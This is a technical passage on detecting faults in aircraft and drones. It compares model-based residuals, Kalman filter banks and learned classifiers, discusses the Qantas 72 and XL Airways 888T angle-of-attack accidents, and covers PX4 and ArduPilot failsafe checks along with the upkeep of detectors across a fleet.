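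### Why a classifier never answers "none of these"

A classifier with a softmax output divides a total probability of 1 among the classes it was trained on. Suppose the classes are "healthy", "left elevon stuck" and "right elevon stuck", and the rudder jams. If the network's raw outputs are 1, 0 and 3, softmax turns them into probabilities of 11%, 4% and 84%, and the classifier reports a stuck right elevon. If a larger rudder fault doubles all three outputs, the probability of a stuck right elevon rises to 98%. The classifier can therefore become more confident as the input moves further from its training data.

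A bank of Kalman filters has the same weakness. The Vireo's three-model detector also divides a total probability of 1 among its models, so it attributes an unlisted fault to whichever model fits least badly. The engineer can guard against this by also checking the size of the innovations. If even the best model predicts poorly, the fault is probably not on the list.

Open-set classifiers add the answer "unknown". The simplest kind gives that answer when the highest probability is too low. With a limit of 90%, it would correctly reject the smaller rudder fault in the example and mistake the larger one for a stuck elevon. Another kind measures how far the network's internal description of the window, *z*, lies from the centre *μ*ⱼ of each known class:

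*d*² = minⱼ (*z* − *μ*ⱼ)ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*z* − *μ*ⱼ)

The matrix *Σ* describes the normal spread within a class. The engineer sets the limit on *d*² using held-back examples of the known classes. A large rudder fault should lie further away than a small one, provided the internal description still contains signs of the fault. A network trained only to tell elevon faults apart does not need information about yaw, so it may lose that information in training without the engineer intending it. A rudder fault could then land in the middle of a known class.

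One-class detectors and autoencoders do not need a list of known faults, because they learn only what healthy flight looks like. They can miss faults too, because some faults produce windows of flight data that an autoencoder reconstructs well. And a result of "unknown" or "abnormal" does not identify the faulty part, so it is of little use to a controller that has to fly on the remaining elevon after the other has failed.

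### Healthy flights that look faulty

A detector that reacts to anything unusual will also react to unusual flying. Raab and Fezans, of the German Aerospace Center, measured this effect for three model-based residuals on an Airbus A320 research aircraft with working sensors. The first two residuals are differences between the measured angle of attack and a calculated one. One uses an inertial angle, calculated from the aircraft's motion over the ground without accounting for wind. The other uses a synthetic angle, calculated from a model of the wing's lift that they fitted to more than 360 flight manoeuvres. The third residual compares the measured angle's rate of change with the rate implied by the gyroscopes and accelerometers.

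The table gives the approximate maximum size of each residual in three healthy manoeuvres. The last column gives the calculated residuals for the slow-down if the sensor's vane had been stuck at 4°.

| Residual | Sharp elevator movements | 20° banked turn in a 42-knot wind | Slowing almost to the stall | The same slow-down with a stuck vane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial angle | 1° | 2° | Near 0° | 5°, rising to 13.5° |
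| Synthetic angle | 1.2° | Near 0° | 2° | 5°, rising to 11.5° |
| Rate of change | 1° per second | 0.15° per second | 0.3° per second | 0.13° per second |

In the turn, the inertial angle rose to 5.2° while the true angle was 3.4°, because banking the aircraft put part of the horizontal wind along its vertical axis. In the slow-down, the synthetic angle was too low because the lift model is linear, whereas real lift levels off near the stall. The two errors occur in different manoeuvres, so an engineer could reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only when both residuals are large.

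Raab and Fezans consider the rate residual promising because neither wind nor the lift model affects it, though they want to test it on real or simulated faults. The detector would probably have to average the residual for many seconds to detect a frozen vane, because the true angle rose by only 0.13° per second (8.5° in about 65 seconds), which is less than the residual's normal fluctuation.

A one-class detector would probably also perform poorly near the stall. Airline crews almost never slow an aircraft almost to a stall, so recordings of ordinary flights contain few examples, and the detector is likely to give the manoeuvre a high anomaly score whether or not there is a fault. Raab and Fezans warn that a false alarm there could confuse a crew with little margin for error. Switching the detector off near the stall would not solve the problem, because that is where a wrong angle of attack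 is most dangerous.

### Tests on faults withheld from training

The direct way to test whether a detector catches unforeseen faults is to leave a whole class of fault out of both training and threshold setting, then measure how often the detector catches it at a known false-alarm rate. The withheld class has to be substantially different from the faults in the training data. A stuck right aileron hardly counts as unforeseen if the training data include a stuck left one, because the two faults are almost mirror images.

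Every fault class is new to a detector that never trains on faults. *Automatic Real-time Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer, 2019) describes one that also needs no data from earlier flights. During the flight, the detector fits a linear equation that predicts the aircraft's roll from the commanded roll and recent measurements, and does the same for pitch and for the errors in both. It updates the equations with every new sample, 25 times a second, and declares an anomaly when a prediction error exceeds 4.5 standard deviations.

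One detector was tested on 22 flights of a model aircraft, 17 of which included a sudden failure of the engine or a control surface. It detected 15 of the 17 failures, after 2 seconds on average and 5.6 seconds at most. It caught all seven engine failures while monitoring only roll and pitch, which shows that a fault in an unmonitored part can show up in other signals. With two misses in 17 failures, the true probability of a miss could still be as high as 33% at 95% confidence.

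The detector also raised two false alarms, one of them on a flight where the real failure came later. The 22 flights lasted 29 minutes in total, so the rate was at least four false alarms an hour. The threshold of 4.5 standard deviations explains much of this. Even with independent Gaussian errors, each of the four monitored signals would exceed it about 0.6 times an hour.

Keipour and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes abrupt failures and may miss gradual ones. Its equations adapt during the flight and can absorb a slow fault, a difficulty it shares with the wind filter. They also assume that the fault begins after the detector has settled, which takes at least 8 seconds. The detector would treat a fault already present at take-off as part of normal behaviour.

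More recent results are similar. The autoencoder that won the 2025 engine contest, trained only on healthy data, gave many false alarms on a new driving cycle. On UAV-SEAD, Wei and colleagues' autoencoder did far worse than decision trees that were given the anomaly categories in advance. *Aircraft Fault Detection via Weight and Bias Analysis* (Chen, 2026) describes a neural network that trains without labels and detects faults from changes in the weights of its first layer. Those changes correlate strongly with the severity of the failure, but the correlation doesn't show what proportion of faults the network detects.

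There are too few public recordings to test detectors rigorously on each class of fault. Keipour and colleagues' flights include seven engine failures, three rudder faults and two elevator faults. If a detector caught both elevator faults without having trained on any, the result would show only that its probability of missing such a fault is below 78%. In UAV-SEAD, 141 flights contain anomalies outside the dataset's four categories, so a researcher could train a detector on the four categories and test it on those flights.

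None of this shows that learned detectors handle unknown faults better than physical models do. To show that, researchers would have to test both on the same withheld faults. Keipour and colleagues could not compare their results directly with those from the Vireo because no shared recordings existed at the time.

### Qantas Flight 72

Two airliner accidents in 2008 involved fault patterns that the designers of the conventional monitoring had not allowed for. On 7 October, an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011), records that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

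Three units supplied the aircraft's flight data, each with its own angle-of-attack value. Two minutes before the upset, one unit began to send brief false values, or spikes, for all its measurements. It marked its inertial data, such as pitch attitude, as invalid, but marked its air data, including angle of attack, as valid. The flight control computers compared the three angles 25 times a second. If a unit's angle differed too much from the middle value for more than 1 second, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. Meanwhile, if either of the first two angles differed too much, the computers ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.

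At the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computers took the average of the first two angles as it stood, without comparing it with the third or limiting how fast it could change. A single spike would be long over by then. On Flight 72, simulations indicate that the events ran as follows:

1. A first spike started the 1.2-second hold, with the last good value at 2.3°.
2. The spike ended within 1 second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
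3. A second spike, of 50.6°, was present when the hold ended. Averaged with the correct 2.3°, it gave about 26°.
4. The computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and moved the elevators 10° to push the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's sidestick had no effect on the pitch.

The algorithm handled a sudden lasting error, a steady drift and a single spike. The ATSB found that the manufacturer's checks had not fully covered frequent spikes from one unit. The flaw led to a pitch-down in only one known case in more than 28 million flight hours.

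The computers detected the first spike, but their rule for accepting the sensor's readings again was faulty. A better detector would have helped only by changing that rule. A jump of 48° between samples is too large to be real, so a learned detector could have given it a high score without having seen examples of the fault. However, it would have needed raw readings at the full sampling rate and a score that responds to brief events. If the readings had been averaged over 9.6 seconds, the window length Wei and colleagues used on drones, a 0.4-second spike would have changed the angle by only 2°.

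The detector would also have needed the authority to shut out the faulty unit. Another warning would have helped little, because the crew were already receiving a stream of them. A detector with that authority must raise very few false alarms. At a rate of one per 1,000 hours, it would have wrongly rejected units 28,000 times over the period in which the flaw caused one accident. A simple counter that rejected a unit after several spikes might have worked as well, if someone had foreseen repeated spikes. Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that, according to the ATSB (2011), false data from any one unit no longer affect it.

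### XL Airways Flight 888T

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 stalled during a check flight and crashed into the sea near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, a summary by the French investigators (BEA), records that two of the three angle-of-attack sensors stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet. Workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without protecting the sensors, and the water inside them froze. *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) reproduces the investigators' findings that the sensors stuck at 4.2° and 3.8° and that the monitoring gave the crew no warning.

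About 40 minutes later, the crew slowed down at 3,000 feet to check that the automatic stall protection worked. The frozen sensors kept it from activating. The third sensor still worked and set off the stall warning at 99 knots, but the crew lost control during the recovery. The Flight Safety Foundation also cites the crew's lack of training for check flights and the low altitude.

Satcom Guru's *737 AoA and Redundancy* (2019) describes the accident as two failed sensors outvoting the good one. The investigators made the narrower finding that the two sensors froze almost together at nearly the same angle, which disabled the protection, while the stall warning still used the third sensor.

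A similar event on an Airbus A321 near Pamplona in 2014 shows the voting more clearly. The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation found that one sensor read a constant 4.2° from eight minutes after take-off. According to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, a flight control computer rejected the data from the working sensor's unit because they differed from those of the two frozen ones. The effect was the opposite of that at Perpignan. *Navigation* (2015), a directive from the European regulator EASA, explains that the blocked sensors activated the stall protection in normal flight, which pushed the nose down. The crew regained control and landed safely.

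Comparing sensors reveals a fault only if their readings differ. The ATSB found that blocked drain holes on one aircraft had led to false airspeeds in all three of its systems at various times. The aircraft detected the problem and disconnected the autopilot, but at first, more urgent-looking engine messages pushed the relevant alert off the screen.

To catch the frozen sensors on Flight 888T, a learned detector would have needed airspeed, weight, flap setting and acceleration as well as the three angle-of-attack readings, so that it could learn how the angle depends on these other quantities. With the three readings alone, a network trained on ordinary flights might well have learned to favour the two steady readings that agreed over the third, which moved. Even with the extra inputs, it could not have detected the fault while the aircraft cruised at a constant angle, because a frozen sensor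 and a working one then give the same reading.

The evidence appeared when the aircraft slowed from nearly 300 knots to 214 during its descent. At the lower speed, the air exerts about half the pressure on the wing, so the wing has to meet it at a larger angle, yet two of the angle readings did not change. This happened about six minutes before the stall warning, in ordinary flying conditions for which a learned detector could have had plenty of training data. A lift model like Raab and Fezans's could have used the same evidence.

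One on-board check did detect a mismatch between the aircraft's weight calculated from the angle of attack and its weight calculated from take-off weight and fuel burned. The aircraft displayed a message telling the crew to check the weight, but they did not notice it. A learned detector would have helped only if the crew had noticed and understood its alarm before they began the test. The US Department of Transportation has since published a rule requiring A320-family aircraft to carry flight control computers that better detect blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

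## Running and maintaining a detector across a fleet

A false-alarm rate that is tolerable on one vehicle can be a nuisance across a fleet. At one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a drone flying two hours a day has one about every 16 months, but a hundred such drones have one every five days. The operator also has to fit the detector onto each vehicle's computer, allow for differences between vehicles, and keep it working after repairs and software updates.

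### Processor load and memory

On a small drone, the detector usually shares a microcontroller with the rest of the flight software. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, estimates position, velocity and attitude with a 24-state extended Kalman filter. It can run several copies of the filter, each with a different combination of inertial sensor and magnetometer, so a bad sensor affects only the copies that use it. With two of each sensor there are four copies, and with four of each there would be 16. In tests on an STM32F7 microcontroller, PX4's developers ran four copies with acceptable processor load and memory use. They advise users to check both on the ground before flying.

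Counting multiplications gives a rough comparison with other detectors. A Kalman filter with *n* states needs about 2*n*³ multiplications per step to update its covariance matrix, unless the software skips multiplications by zero. The propeller-damage network that Torre and colleagues built has about 100,000 weights and multiplies by each one once per window. The table assumes 100 filter steps a second, ten windows a second and four bytes per number.

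| Detector | Multiplications per second | Memory for the matrices or weights |
|---|---|---|
| One filter with 24 states | 2.8 million | 2.3 kB |
| Seven filters with 12 states each | 2.4 million | 4 kB |
| 22 filters with 12 states each | 7.6 million | 13 kB |
| Propeller-damage network | 1 million | 400 kB |

These estimates leave out the filters' measurement corrections and the network's frequency analysis. They suggest that memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic for this network. Storing each weight in one byte would cut its memory to 100 kB, but the rounding changes the outputs, so the engineer would have to retest the network. Calculating the gain in advance would cut a 12-state filter's arithmetic to a few hundred multiplications per step.

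The data link can matter more than the processor. A 100-sample window lasts one second at 100 samples a second, but 20 seconds if the detector runs on the ground and receives only five a second by radio.

### Adding components and faults

A bank of filters that covers the healthy aircraft, every single-rotor fault and every pair of faults needs

1 + *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2

models for *n* rotors. A six-rotor aircraft needs 7 models without the pairs and 22 with them, and an eight-rotor aircraft needs 9 and 37. The engineer can derive each new model from the same equations by reducing the thrust of one or two rotors, so most of the extra cost is computing. More models also make it more likely that two of them predict nearly the same motion.

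A classifier with one class per combination needs just as many outputs, but each extra output adds only 257 weights to the propeller-damage network. Collecting examples takes much more work. With five flights per condition, 7 conditions take 35 flights and 22 take 110. If each rotor can have three levels of damage, there are 154 conditions, which take 770 flights.

A network with one output per rotor, like Sarker and colleagues', can describe any combination of damage with six outputs. The engineer still needs evidence of how it performs when several rotors are damaged, because their flights had only one damaged rotor at a time.

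Adding a new fault type to a detector can also affect how well it recognises the old ones. In a softmax classifier or a bank of filters, the new class or model takes probability from the others, so the engineer has to test them all again. A separate residual for a new component leaves the existing residuals unchanged but adds its own false alarms.

### The Danish Navy's target drones

In *A Framework for Diagnosis of Critical Faults in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Hansen, Blanke and Adrian (2014) analysed flight data from the Danish Navy's Banshee target-practice drones, which carry no duplicate sensors or actuators. The drones are of the same type, but different payloads and engines cause small differences in weight and handling.

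To allow for these differences, the researchers used a very simple model that adjusts itself in flight. For roll, the residual is

*e* = *p* − *aδ* − *b*

where *p* is the measured roll rate and *δ* the commanded aileron angle. The constants *a* and *b* describe the individual aircraft. Similar equations for pitch and yaw bring the total to seven constants. After each sample, the detector shifts the constants slightly in the direction that reduces the residual. If the residual changes abruptly, it stops adjusting them, because otherwise the model would adapt to the fault.

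Hansen and Blanke (2013), in *Control Surface Fault Diagnosis with Specified Detection Probability*, describe the test for an abrupt change. It compares two averages over a window of *N* samples:

*T* = *N* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

Here *m*₀ is the average distance of the residual from zero, and *m*₁ is its average distance from the window's median. In healthy flight the median is near zero, so the two are almost equal and *T* is small. A fault shifts the median and makes *m*₀ larger than *m*₁. For the yaw residual, with a window of 75 samples and a threshold of 50, the detector declares a fault when *m*₀ is about 1.95 times *m*₁.

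This test suits a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian and fitted the recorded residuals much better. Hansen and Blanke chose the threshold from healthy flights, and for two of them estimated that *T* would exceed 50 in 0.01% of samples. The 2014 paper gives 0.05% for the same threshold, based on three flights and possibly a different residual. At five samples a second, these rates amount to about two and nine samples an hour, so a few flights are not enough to establish a fleet's false-alarm rate.

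The recordings include real faults, which are rare in this field. On one flight, a drone lost control of an aileron and crashed. *T* was above the threshold for 98% of the samples that Hansen and Blanke assigned to the fault, and first crossed it 12 to 14 seconds before the drone went out of control. They ran the detector after the flight, but a warning that early could have given the operator time to release the parachute.

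In another, much milder fault, a servo slipped by some teeth on its gear, which offset the aileron but left the drone flyable. Hansen and Blanke found 58% of the samples above the threshold. For what seems to be the same fault, the 2014 paper gives about 50% in one place and 10% in another. The detector took 20 seconds to declare the fault, which Hansen and colleagues attribute to the window. The fault showed up more clearly in the adjusted constants than in the residual, so they recommend monitoring both.

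They also built a check for the airspeed probe, which can ice up. It compares three airspeed values with one another: the probe's reading, an estimate from satellite-measured ground speed and estimated wind, and an estimate from engine speed. A probe fault disturbs the two comparisons that include the probe but not the one between the estimates. The operator can then command the autopilot to fly without the airspeed reading. Both estimates rely on the probe to stay accurate, so they become less certain once the detector rejects it.

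The Danish work shows that one simple set of equations can follow aircraft that differ slightly, without a wind-tunnel model of each. The work doesn't show how much the self-adjustment helps, because neither paper compares it with a fixed model or gives results for individual aircraft. The control-surface study covers about 21 hours of flight, so even zero false alarms would show only that the false-alarm rate is below about one every seven hours.

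### Moving a detector to another airframe

PX4's navigation filter works on both multicopters and aeroplanes because it predicts motion from the gyroscopes and accelerometers alone. Like the kinematic check on an airspeed probe, it therefore can't reveal a stuck elevon. For similar reasons, Kabaoglu and Sariel criticise using one filter for every type of vehicle. They add that the filter's noise settings depend on the hardware and its calibration, and that manufacturers often publish only average values, or none.

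Some settings take little work to adapt to a new aircraft. For example, PX4 needs drag constants to estimate wind on a multicopter. The user flies the aircraft back and forth, from side to side, and up and down in still air, and a script calculates the constants from the log. A detector like the Vireo's would take much more work to adapt, because its designers would have to repeat the chirp flights and servo tests on the new aircraft, then set the thresholds again.

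Learned detectors can also be sensitive to differences between airframes. Torre and colleagues' classifier worked on a larger quadcopter but not on a hexacopter, and an off-centre weight disrupted Tong and colleagues' classifier. Two drones of the same model could differ in the same way if their batteries were in different positions.

An engineer can check whether one threshold will work for the whole fleet by measuring how much the false-alarm rate varies between aircraft. To get the rate for each aircraft, the engineer trains the detector on all the others and tests it on that one.

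### What PX4 and ArduPilot check

PX4 and ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, both compare each measurement with their filter's prediction. They divide the difference, called the innovation, by a limit, usually a set number of standard deviations, to get a test ratio. According to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, which documents an older version of its filter, the filter rejects a measurement when the ratio is above 1, and good sensors typically give ratios below 0.3.

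Rejecting a measurement protects the estimate for a while but does not show whether the measurement or the prediction is wrong. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, if the GPS position disagrees with the filter's prediction for long enough, usually about seven seconds, the filter resets to the GPS position. This helps if the prediction has drifted, but if the GPS error has lasted that long, the reset introduces it into the vehicle's estimated position.

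Further checks monitor the behaviour of the whole vehicle. The table lists some from PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, ArduPilot's page on its filter failsafe, and ArduPilot's *VTOL Motor Thrust Loss Detection*, which covers aircraft that take off vertically.

| Check | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt (PX4) | Tilt differs from the commanded tilt by more than a set angle, for 1 second by default | Ends the flight and can release a parachute, but only if the user has enabled this |
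| Altitude loss (PX4) | A rotary-wing vehicle drops too far below its reference altitude | Same as for tilt |
| Motor current (PX4) | Current is too far from the value expected for the command | Warning by default |
| Two satellite receivers (PX4) | Positions differ by more than 5 m horizontally or 10 m vertically for 2 seconds | Warning by default |
| Position estimate (ArduPilot) | Two of the error measures for compass, position and velocity exceed a threshold for 1 second | Lands by default in modes that need satellite positioning |
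| Thrust loss (ArduPilot) | The aircraft is nearly level and near full throttle but sinks for 1 second | Warning |

PX4's default of taking no action in flight makes sense because a false alarm could end a flight. In *Flight Termination triggered due to attitude failure*, a discussion on PX4's forum, a user describes a drone whose flight was terminated because the software detected a tilt of more than 60°. The user believes the drone was level and the tilt was an estimation error. Another participant suspected a failed motor, and the excerpt does not establish the cause.

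ArduPilot's users can set the threshold for the position estimate. Lowering it to 0.6 makes the drone react sooner but may force a landing during aggressive manoeuvres. A threshold between 0.8 and 1.0 makes such landings rarer, but a drone with a bad compass flies further off course before it lands.

ArduPilot can also run one filter per inertial unit and switch to whichever has the smallest errors. ArduPilot's *EKF3 Affinity and Lane Switching* shows a simulated aeroplane with one of its two airspeed sensors stuck at a constant reading. The software switched to the other sensor only after the aeroplane sped up, because until then the stuck reading was close to the true airspeed. The frozen angle-of-attack sensors on Flight 888T were undetectable in steady flight for the same reason.

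PX4's *Motor Failure Recovery* explains that the motor checks require the electronic speed controllers, which drive the motors, to report data to the autopilot, and that the user must tune the current limits for each vehicle. In the forum discussion *Missing ESC Telemetry Amp Data Causing Motor Failure Warning*, a user reported motor-failure warnings before take-off with speed controllers that sent other data but no current readings.

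PX4 can respond to a motor failure by redistributing thrust, if the user has enabled this feature. On a six-rotor drone, it can stop the motor opposite the failed one, which leaves four symmetric rotors and two-thirds of the thrust. PX4 keeps the failed motor flagged until the motors shut down after landing, because a motor it has stopped on purpose would otherwise look healthy again.

All the checks in the table use fixed rules with adjustable limits, not trained networks. One likely reason is that the same software has to run on many different home-built and commercial vehicles, and a user can adjust a limit without collecting training data. However, ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* warns that the basic failsafe for aeroplanes does not detect motor failures or faults in the autopilot's own hardware.

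### Driverless cars

Driverless cars can carry more duplicate hardware than a small drone. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describes a second braking system that takes over if the main one fails, and two steering drives with separate controllers and power supplies. Each critical driving system has independent power sources, and separate backup collision-avoidance systems monitor the road.

Waymo (2017) also describes thousands of checks each second to diagnose problems and handle faults safely. With so many checks, each one must have a very low false-alarm rate, though the number of checks does not indicate how many faults they catch. A thousand independent checks a second make 3.6 million an hour. Keeping false alarms to one per 1,000 hours would allow only one error in 3.6 billion checks, unless the car waits for further evidence before it acts.

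When the car can't continue its trip, it falls back to what Waymo (2020) calls a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop. An aeroplane can't do this in the air. But the detector must still catch the fault while the car has the brakes, steering and power it needs to stop, and a false alarm that stops a car in fast traffic is itself dangerous.

### Repairs, retraining and updates

A repair can change what is normal for a vehicle. A new propeller may draw a different current at the same command, so the old limits could cause false alarms or hide a fault. PX4's instructions for the rear propeller on some vertical take-off aircraft are a good model for testing a detector after a repair. The user checks logs from normal flights, including those in the strongest expected wind, to confirm that the fault conditions never last long. The user then stops the motor by command at a safe altitude and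 checks that the software reports the failure.

Self-adjusting detectors need less retuning, but they can hide a bad repair. If a mechanic fits an aileron linkage one tooth out of place, the constant *b* in the Danish model absorbs the offset. Operators would find the error by comparing each aircraft's constants before and after the repair, and with those of the rest of the fleet.

Retraining carries a similar risk. The mild control-surface faults in the Danish recordings lasted 2 hours and 39 minutes, about an eighth of the flight time in that study. The drones kept flying, so an operator who labelled every completed flight healthy would have trained the next detector to classify a slipped servo as normal. Someone has to inspect flights before adding them to the training set and hold some back for testing.

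Updates to other software can also change a detector's behaviour. The user in the PX4 forum discussion had versions 1.15.2 and 1.16.2 and described a 60° limit on the roll or pitch angle. PX4's current documentation describes a limit on the difference between the actual and commanded tilt. If a drone leans 40° on command and a gust tips it to 65°, a 60° limit on the angle would end the flight, but a 60° limit on the difference would not, because the difference is 25°. If the drone rolls 35° left when the command is 35° right, only the limit on the difference would end the flight, because the difference is 70°. Tests of the old rule are therefore little help in predicting how the new one will behave, even if the limit is set to the same number.

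Changes that seem unrelated to fault detection can affect learned detectors. Filtering vibration out of the gyroscope signal might improve control but remove the evidence that a propeller-damage classifier uses. Retuning the controller changes the normal roll-angle error, which was the only input to Freeman's anomaly score. A model that predicts roll rate from the aileron command is less sensitive to retuning, although larger or faster manoeuvres could still push its residual over the threshold.

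To trace such effects, the operator needs to store the detector's code, the autopilot version, all settings, the model's constants or the network's weights, the flights used for training and for setting the threshold, and a list of the parts fitted to each vehicle. Victor (2021) describes a safety determination that Waymo makes before deploying a new software release, when the company can review such evidence.

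The quickest way to test an update is to run the new detector on stored flights, including every recorded fault. This works only if the updated vehicle still produces the same signals. PX4 can replay logs through its navigation filter only if the vehicle was running a single copy of the filter, so an operator who runs several copies to catch more sensor faults cannot use replay to test new filter settings.

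The operator can also run the new detector on the fleet and record its alarms without letting it act on them. A hundred drones flying two hours a day would collect 3,000 hours in 15 days, enough to show a false-alarm rate below one per 1,000 hours if no false alarm occurs. Missed detections take far longer to measure. If a component fails once in 1,000 hours, it would take the same fleet about four years for the 299 faults needed to show a miss probability below 1% to occur, so the operator must rely mainly on stored and injected faults.

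## Combining a model with a learned detector

A model-based detector makes errors where its equations describe the vehicle poorly, and a learned detector makes them where it has little training data. A hybrid combines the two so that each can make up for the other's errors. The four main ways to build one are to feed the model's residuals to a classifier, use a network to correct the model's predictions, penalise a network's outputs during training when they violate physical equations, or run two complete detectors and combine their alarms.

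### A classifier that takes residuals as input

The software calculates several residuals, cuts them into windows and passes each window to a classifier trained on labelled faults. The Vireo's roll residual alone is not enough to distinguish a right elevon stuck up from a left one stuck down. The first raises the nose and the second lowers it, so a classifier that also receives a pitch residual can learn to tell them apart. An engineer could write that rule by hand, but the classifier helps more when faults differ in how several residuals develop over time. Kabaoglu and Sariel also describe a network that uses the outputs of several models to classify the fault, much as a bank of filters does.

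This design needs less training data than a classifier that works on raw measurements. Roll rate changes with every manoeuvre, but a good residual stays near zero unless there is a fault, so the classifier doesn't have to learn how the aircraft flies. It still needs examples of each fault and has no class for faults outside that set. Model errors also affect the residual it receives. At 20 metres per second, the Vireo's fixed-speed model can produce a residual of 27° per second without a fault, and a classifier trained only at the design speed would probably report one.

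*A method of fault diagnosis for flight control system* (2026) combines an unknown-input observer with a one-dimensional convolutional network, which slides short filters along a time series to find patterns. Such an observer can remove the effect of gusts from the residuals before they reach a network, so the training flights need to cover fewer kinds of wind, but it also removes some or all of the signal from any fault that acts like a gust. Giving the network the raw measurements as well would restore some of that information, but would again require training flights in many kinds of wind.

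A learned component can also set the threshold. *Physics-informed machine learning for sensor fault detection with flight test data* (2020) fits a linear model to recordings of typical behaviour, and a Kalman observer uses that model to estimate one sensor's reading from related sensors. A decision tree uses other measurements to determine how large a lasting deviation must be to count as a fault. This saves the engineer from writing an adaptive threshold by hand, but the tree's reliability is limited by the range of conditions in its training data.

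### A network that corrects the model

A network can instead learn the part of the vehicle's behaviour that the equations leave out. The prediction is then

*p̂* = *p̂*ₘ + *c*

where *p̂*ₘ comes from the physical model and *c* is the network's correction. On the Vireo, a network that receives the airspeed can learn to add the 27° per second that the fixed-speed model leaves out at 20 metres per second.

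*Nonlinear System Identification Nano-drone Benchmark* (2025) compared this design with its parts on a very small drone. The physical model and the corrected model predicted the drone's motion best, followed by a network without physics and an LSTM. Small errors add up when a model predicts many steps ahead, and the physical model limits this drift because the network only has to learn minor corrections. However, the benchmark measured prediction, and a model that predicts better does not always detect faults better. If the network's inputs include measurements that the fault has already changed, the network may predict the fault's effect and remove it from the residual.

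The engineer can limit this risk by training only on healthy flights and by capping the correction. With a cap of 15° per second, the residual in the Vireo example falls from 27° to 12° per second, just below the threshold of 12.5° per second. In the worst case, the correction cancels 15° per second of a real fault's effect, so the corrected residual is sure to cross the threshold only if the fault shifts the original residual by at least 27.5° per second. These figures leave out noise and the smoothing filter. A smaller cap would hide less of a fault but leave more of the model's error.

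Networks can also work inside a Kalman filter. *Neural Aided Kalman Filtering for UAV State Estimation in Degraded Sensing Environments* (2026) describes earlier designs in which LSTMs replace the filter's prediction or a small network sets its gain. In the paper's own design, a network outputs a prediction and an uncertainty, and the filter includes that uncertainty in its covariance. If the uncertainty grows in unfamiliar conditions, the filter should give fewer false alarms there. But a fault also creates unfamiliar measurements, and the extra uncertainty could then hide the fault. If a network sets the gain, the usual formula no longer gives the innovation's covariance, so the engineer has to set the detection threshold from healthy flights instead of the chi-square distribution.

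In *Neural network-assisted sliding mode observer for fault diagnosis*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) built a corrected observer for the control surfaces of a flying-wing drone. It detected a 30% loss of a surface's effectiveness within 1.07 seconds and a surface jammed at a small angle within 0.63 seconds. Its performance fell by less than 5% with 10% more sensor noise and gusts of up to 8 metres per second.

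The areas under the ROC curve were 0.971 and 0.986, but even these high values can be too low for use in flight. If healthy and faulty residuals were Gaussian with equal spread, an area of 0.971 would mean the fault shifts the residual by about 2.7 standard deviations. With independent samples at 50 Hz and a threshold set for one false alarm per 1,000 hours, detecting that shift would take about 24 seconds on average.

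ANITI (2026), an AI research institute in Toulouse, goes further and replaces the equations with learned models, while keeping the structure of an observer. Each air-data sensor has two models, one based on the relations between sensors at a given moment and the other on how the readings change over time. The scheme detects a fault from the difference between measurement and estimate, then combines the available values in a weighted average that a faulty sensor should hardly affect. The scheme needs no aerodynamic model, but all its estimates depend on the training flights.

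### Physical equations in the training loss

An engineer can also add a physical equation to the loss. Take a network that estimates the angle of attack from other sensors. In wings-level flight without wind, the true angle changes at the pitch rate *q* minus the rate *g* at which the flight path bends upwards. The loss could then be

*L* = (1 − *w*)·*L*(data) + *w*·average of (d*α̂*/d*t* − *q* + *g*)²

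where *α̂* is the estimated angle and *w* the weight of the physics term. The first term penalises estimates that differ from the recorded angle, and the second penalises estimates that change in a physically impossible way.

Adding a penalty to the loss for violating a physical equation can reduce the data a network needs and discourage implausible estimates, but it doesn't guarantee plausible estimates in flight, because the penalty applies only during training. The penalty can also make estimates worse where the equation is inaccurate. For example, a loss that assumed a linear lift curve would push estimates the wrong way near the stall.

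*Hybrid Kalman filter and physics-informed long short-term memory network* (2026) uses a long short-term memory (LSTM) network as a backup for an aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. An extended Kalman filter detects a fault from its innovations, then confirms it by checking the sensor's estimated bias and gain. If both sensors fail, the LSTM estimates the angle. On flight data from the ATTAS research aircraft with injected faults, the system detected ramp faults within 0.18 seconds. The estimates after a double failure were best when the physics term made up 15% of the loss.

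The Kalman filter detects the faults, so the network does not make detection faster. Mersha and colleagues measured the same detection time, 0.18 seconds, for a filter without a network. The network helps after detection, when no healthy sensor remains.

The paper also reports that the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the false-alarm rate is lower. That limit is too low if the calculation treats neighbouring samples from one flight as independent trials.

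*Physics-informed transformer with residual analysis and adaptive threshold Kalman filter* (Mersha and Dai, 2026) compares two detectors on ATTAS data. The first estimates the angle of attack with a transformer, a network that relates all the moments in a time window to one another. Its training adjusts the weight of the physics term automatically. The second is a Kalman filter with an adaptive threshold.

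| | Physics-informed transformer | Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|
| Average false-positive rate with a noisy sensor | 0 | 12.8 ± 19.8 |
| Delay for ramp faults | 0.44 s | 0.18 s |

The false-positive rates, presumably percentages, come from an elevator manoeuvre in which the noise had 10% of the signal's power. The noise was therefore large, with a standard deviation about 32% of the signal's root-mean-square value. If 19.8 is a standard deviation, the filter probably gave few false alarms in some runs and very many in others. As in the group's earlier comparison, unequal thresholds could explain the difference in delay. Mersha and Dai also found that the transformer needs far more computing power.

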